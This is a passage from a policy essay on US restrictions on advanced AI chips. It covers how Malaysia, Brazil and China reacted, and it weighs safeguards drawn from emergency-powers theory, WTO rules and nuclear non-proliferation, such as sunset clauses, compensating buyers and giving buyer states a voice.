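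Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries named in November. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply two days after the American announcement, before Malaysia had received formal notice of the requirements. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements arrived officially, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

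By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Agreement given for that reason is weak evidence that Malaysians consider the rule fair.

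Five days later Anwar sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact, because the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, would take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). In mid-November Brazil's government was still assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

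China reacted more sharply. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its law to dealings between other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. China has export controls of its own, including on gallium, so its objection in principle is not entirely convincing. Its complaint about jurisdiction is still serious, because telling a Malaysian data centre which customers to serve needs a better justification than the ordinary power of a state to control what leaves its own ports.

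These governments are talking about jobs, investment and sovereignty, and hardly at all about whether advanced AI is dangerous, which is natural since Washington presented the rules as a matter of its own security. We therefore don't know how they would respond to a limit that applied equally to American companies and came with evidence of a shared danger. The AI Diffusion Rule suggests that some importing states can get their objections heard, but the allies who protested had influence in Washington that many poorer countries lack.

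### Safeguards

Designing the restriction differently can meet some of these objections. The most useful proposals come from constitutional theory, trade law and nuclear policy, where people have long dealt with emergency powers and dangerous exports.

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should lapse every two months unless the legislature renews them by growing majorities, starting with a simple majority and rising to 60%, then 70%, and 80% from then on. Supplier states could adapt this by letting three of the five start a restriction for six months, requiring four to renew it once, and all five after that. Requiring three to agree at the start would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. However, one state could end a restriction while the danger was still growing, perhaps because its chip companies were losing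 money.

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a member act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the member must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A compute restriction could carry the same obligations, and the supplier states could share the power to appoint the reviewers. The reviewers would need to see the evidence that companies redact, or they could do little more than endorse a summary.

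**Shared benefits.** Suppose a restriction lowers everyone's risk by an amount worth 10 units to the supplier states and 10 to the buyers, but costs the suppliers 2 and the buyers 15. The world gains 3 overall, but the buyers lose 5. If the suppliers pay the buyers 6, the suppliers still gain 2 and the buyers gain 1. If the restriction cost the buyers 19, no payment could make both sides better off, because the total cost of 21 would exceed the total benefit of 20. A supplier state's willingness to compensate buyers is therefore a rough test of whether it believes its own argument. Compensation also weakens the incentive to race, as in Tan's model.

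Supplier states could compensate chip buyers with computing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which countries can buy if their normal supply fails for political reasons and they accept inspections. Supplier states could similarly guarantee capacity for hospitals, universities and companies that run approved models. But chip buyers would have a grievance if supplier states asked for restraint and kept training larger models themselves. Many states without nuclear weapons have the same grievance about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many of the states without weapons resent the treaty because they think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament.

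Restricted countries could elect members to the body that sets the threshold and hears appeals, perhaps through regional groups such as ASEAN. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the executive council would at first consist only of the United States and China. A stronger arrangement would require separate majorities of supplier states and of buyers. That would give buyers a veto, but they could use it to block an urgently needed restriction.

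The conflict between speed and consent is less severe if supplier states and buyers decide at different times. Supplier states could use the emergency argument to justify starting a short restriction by themselves, but need the buyers' agreement to extend it. The buyers would then have several months to examine the evidence, and the supplier states would have a strong reason to show it to them.
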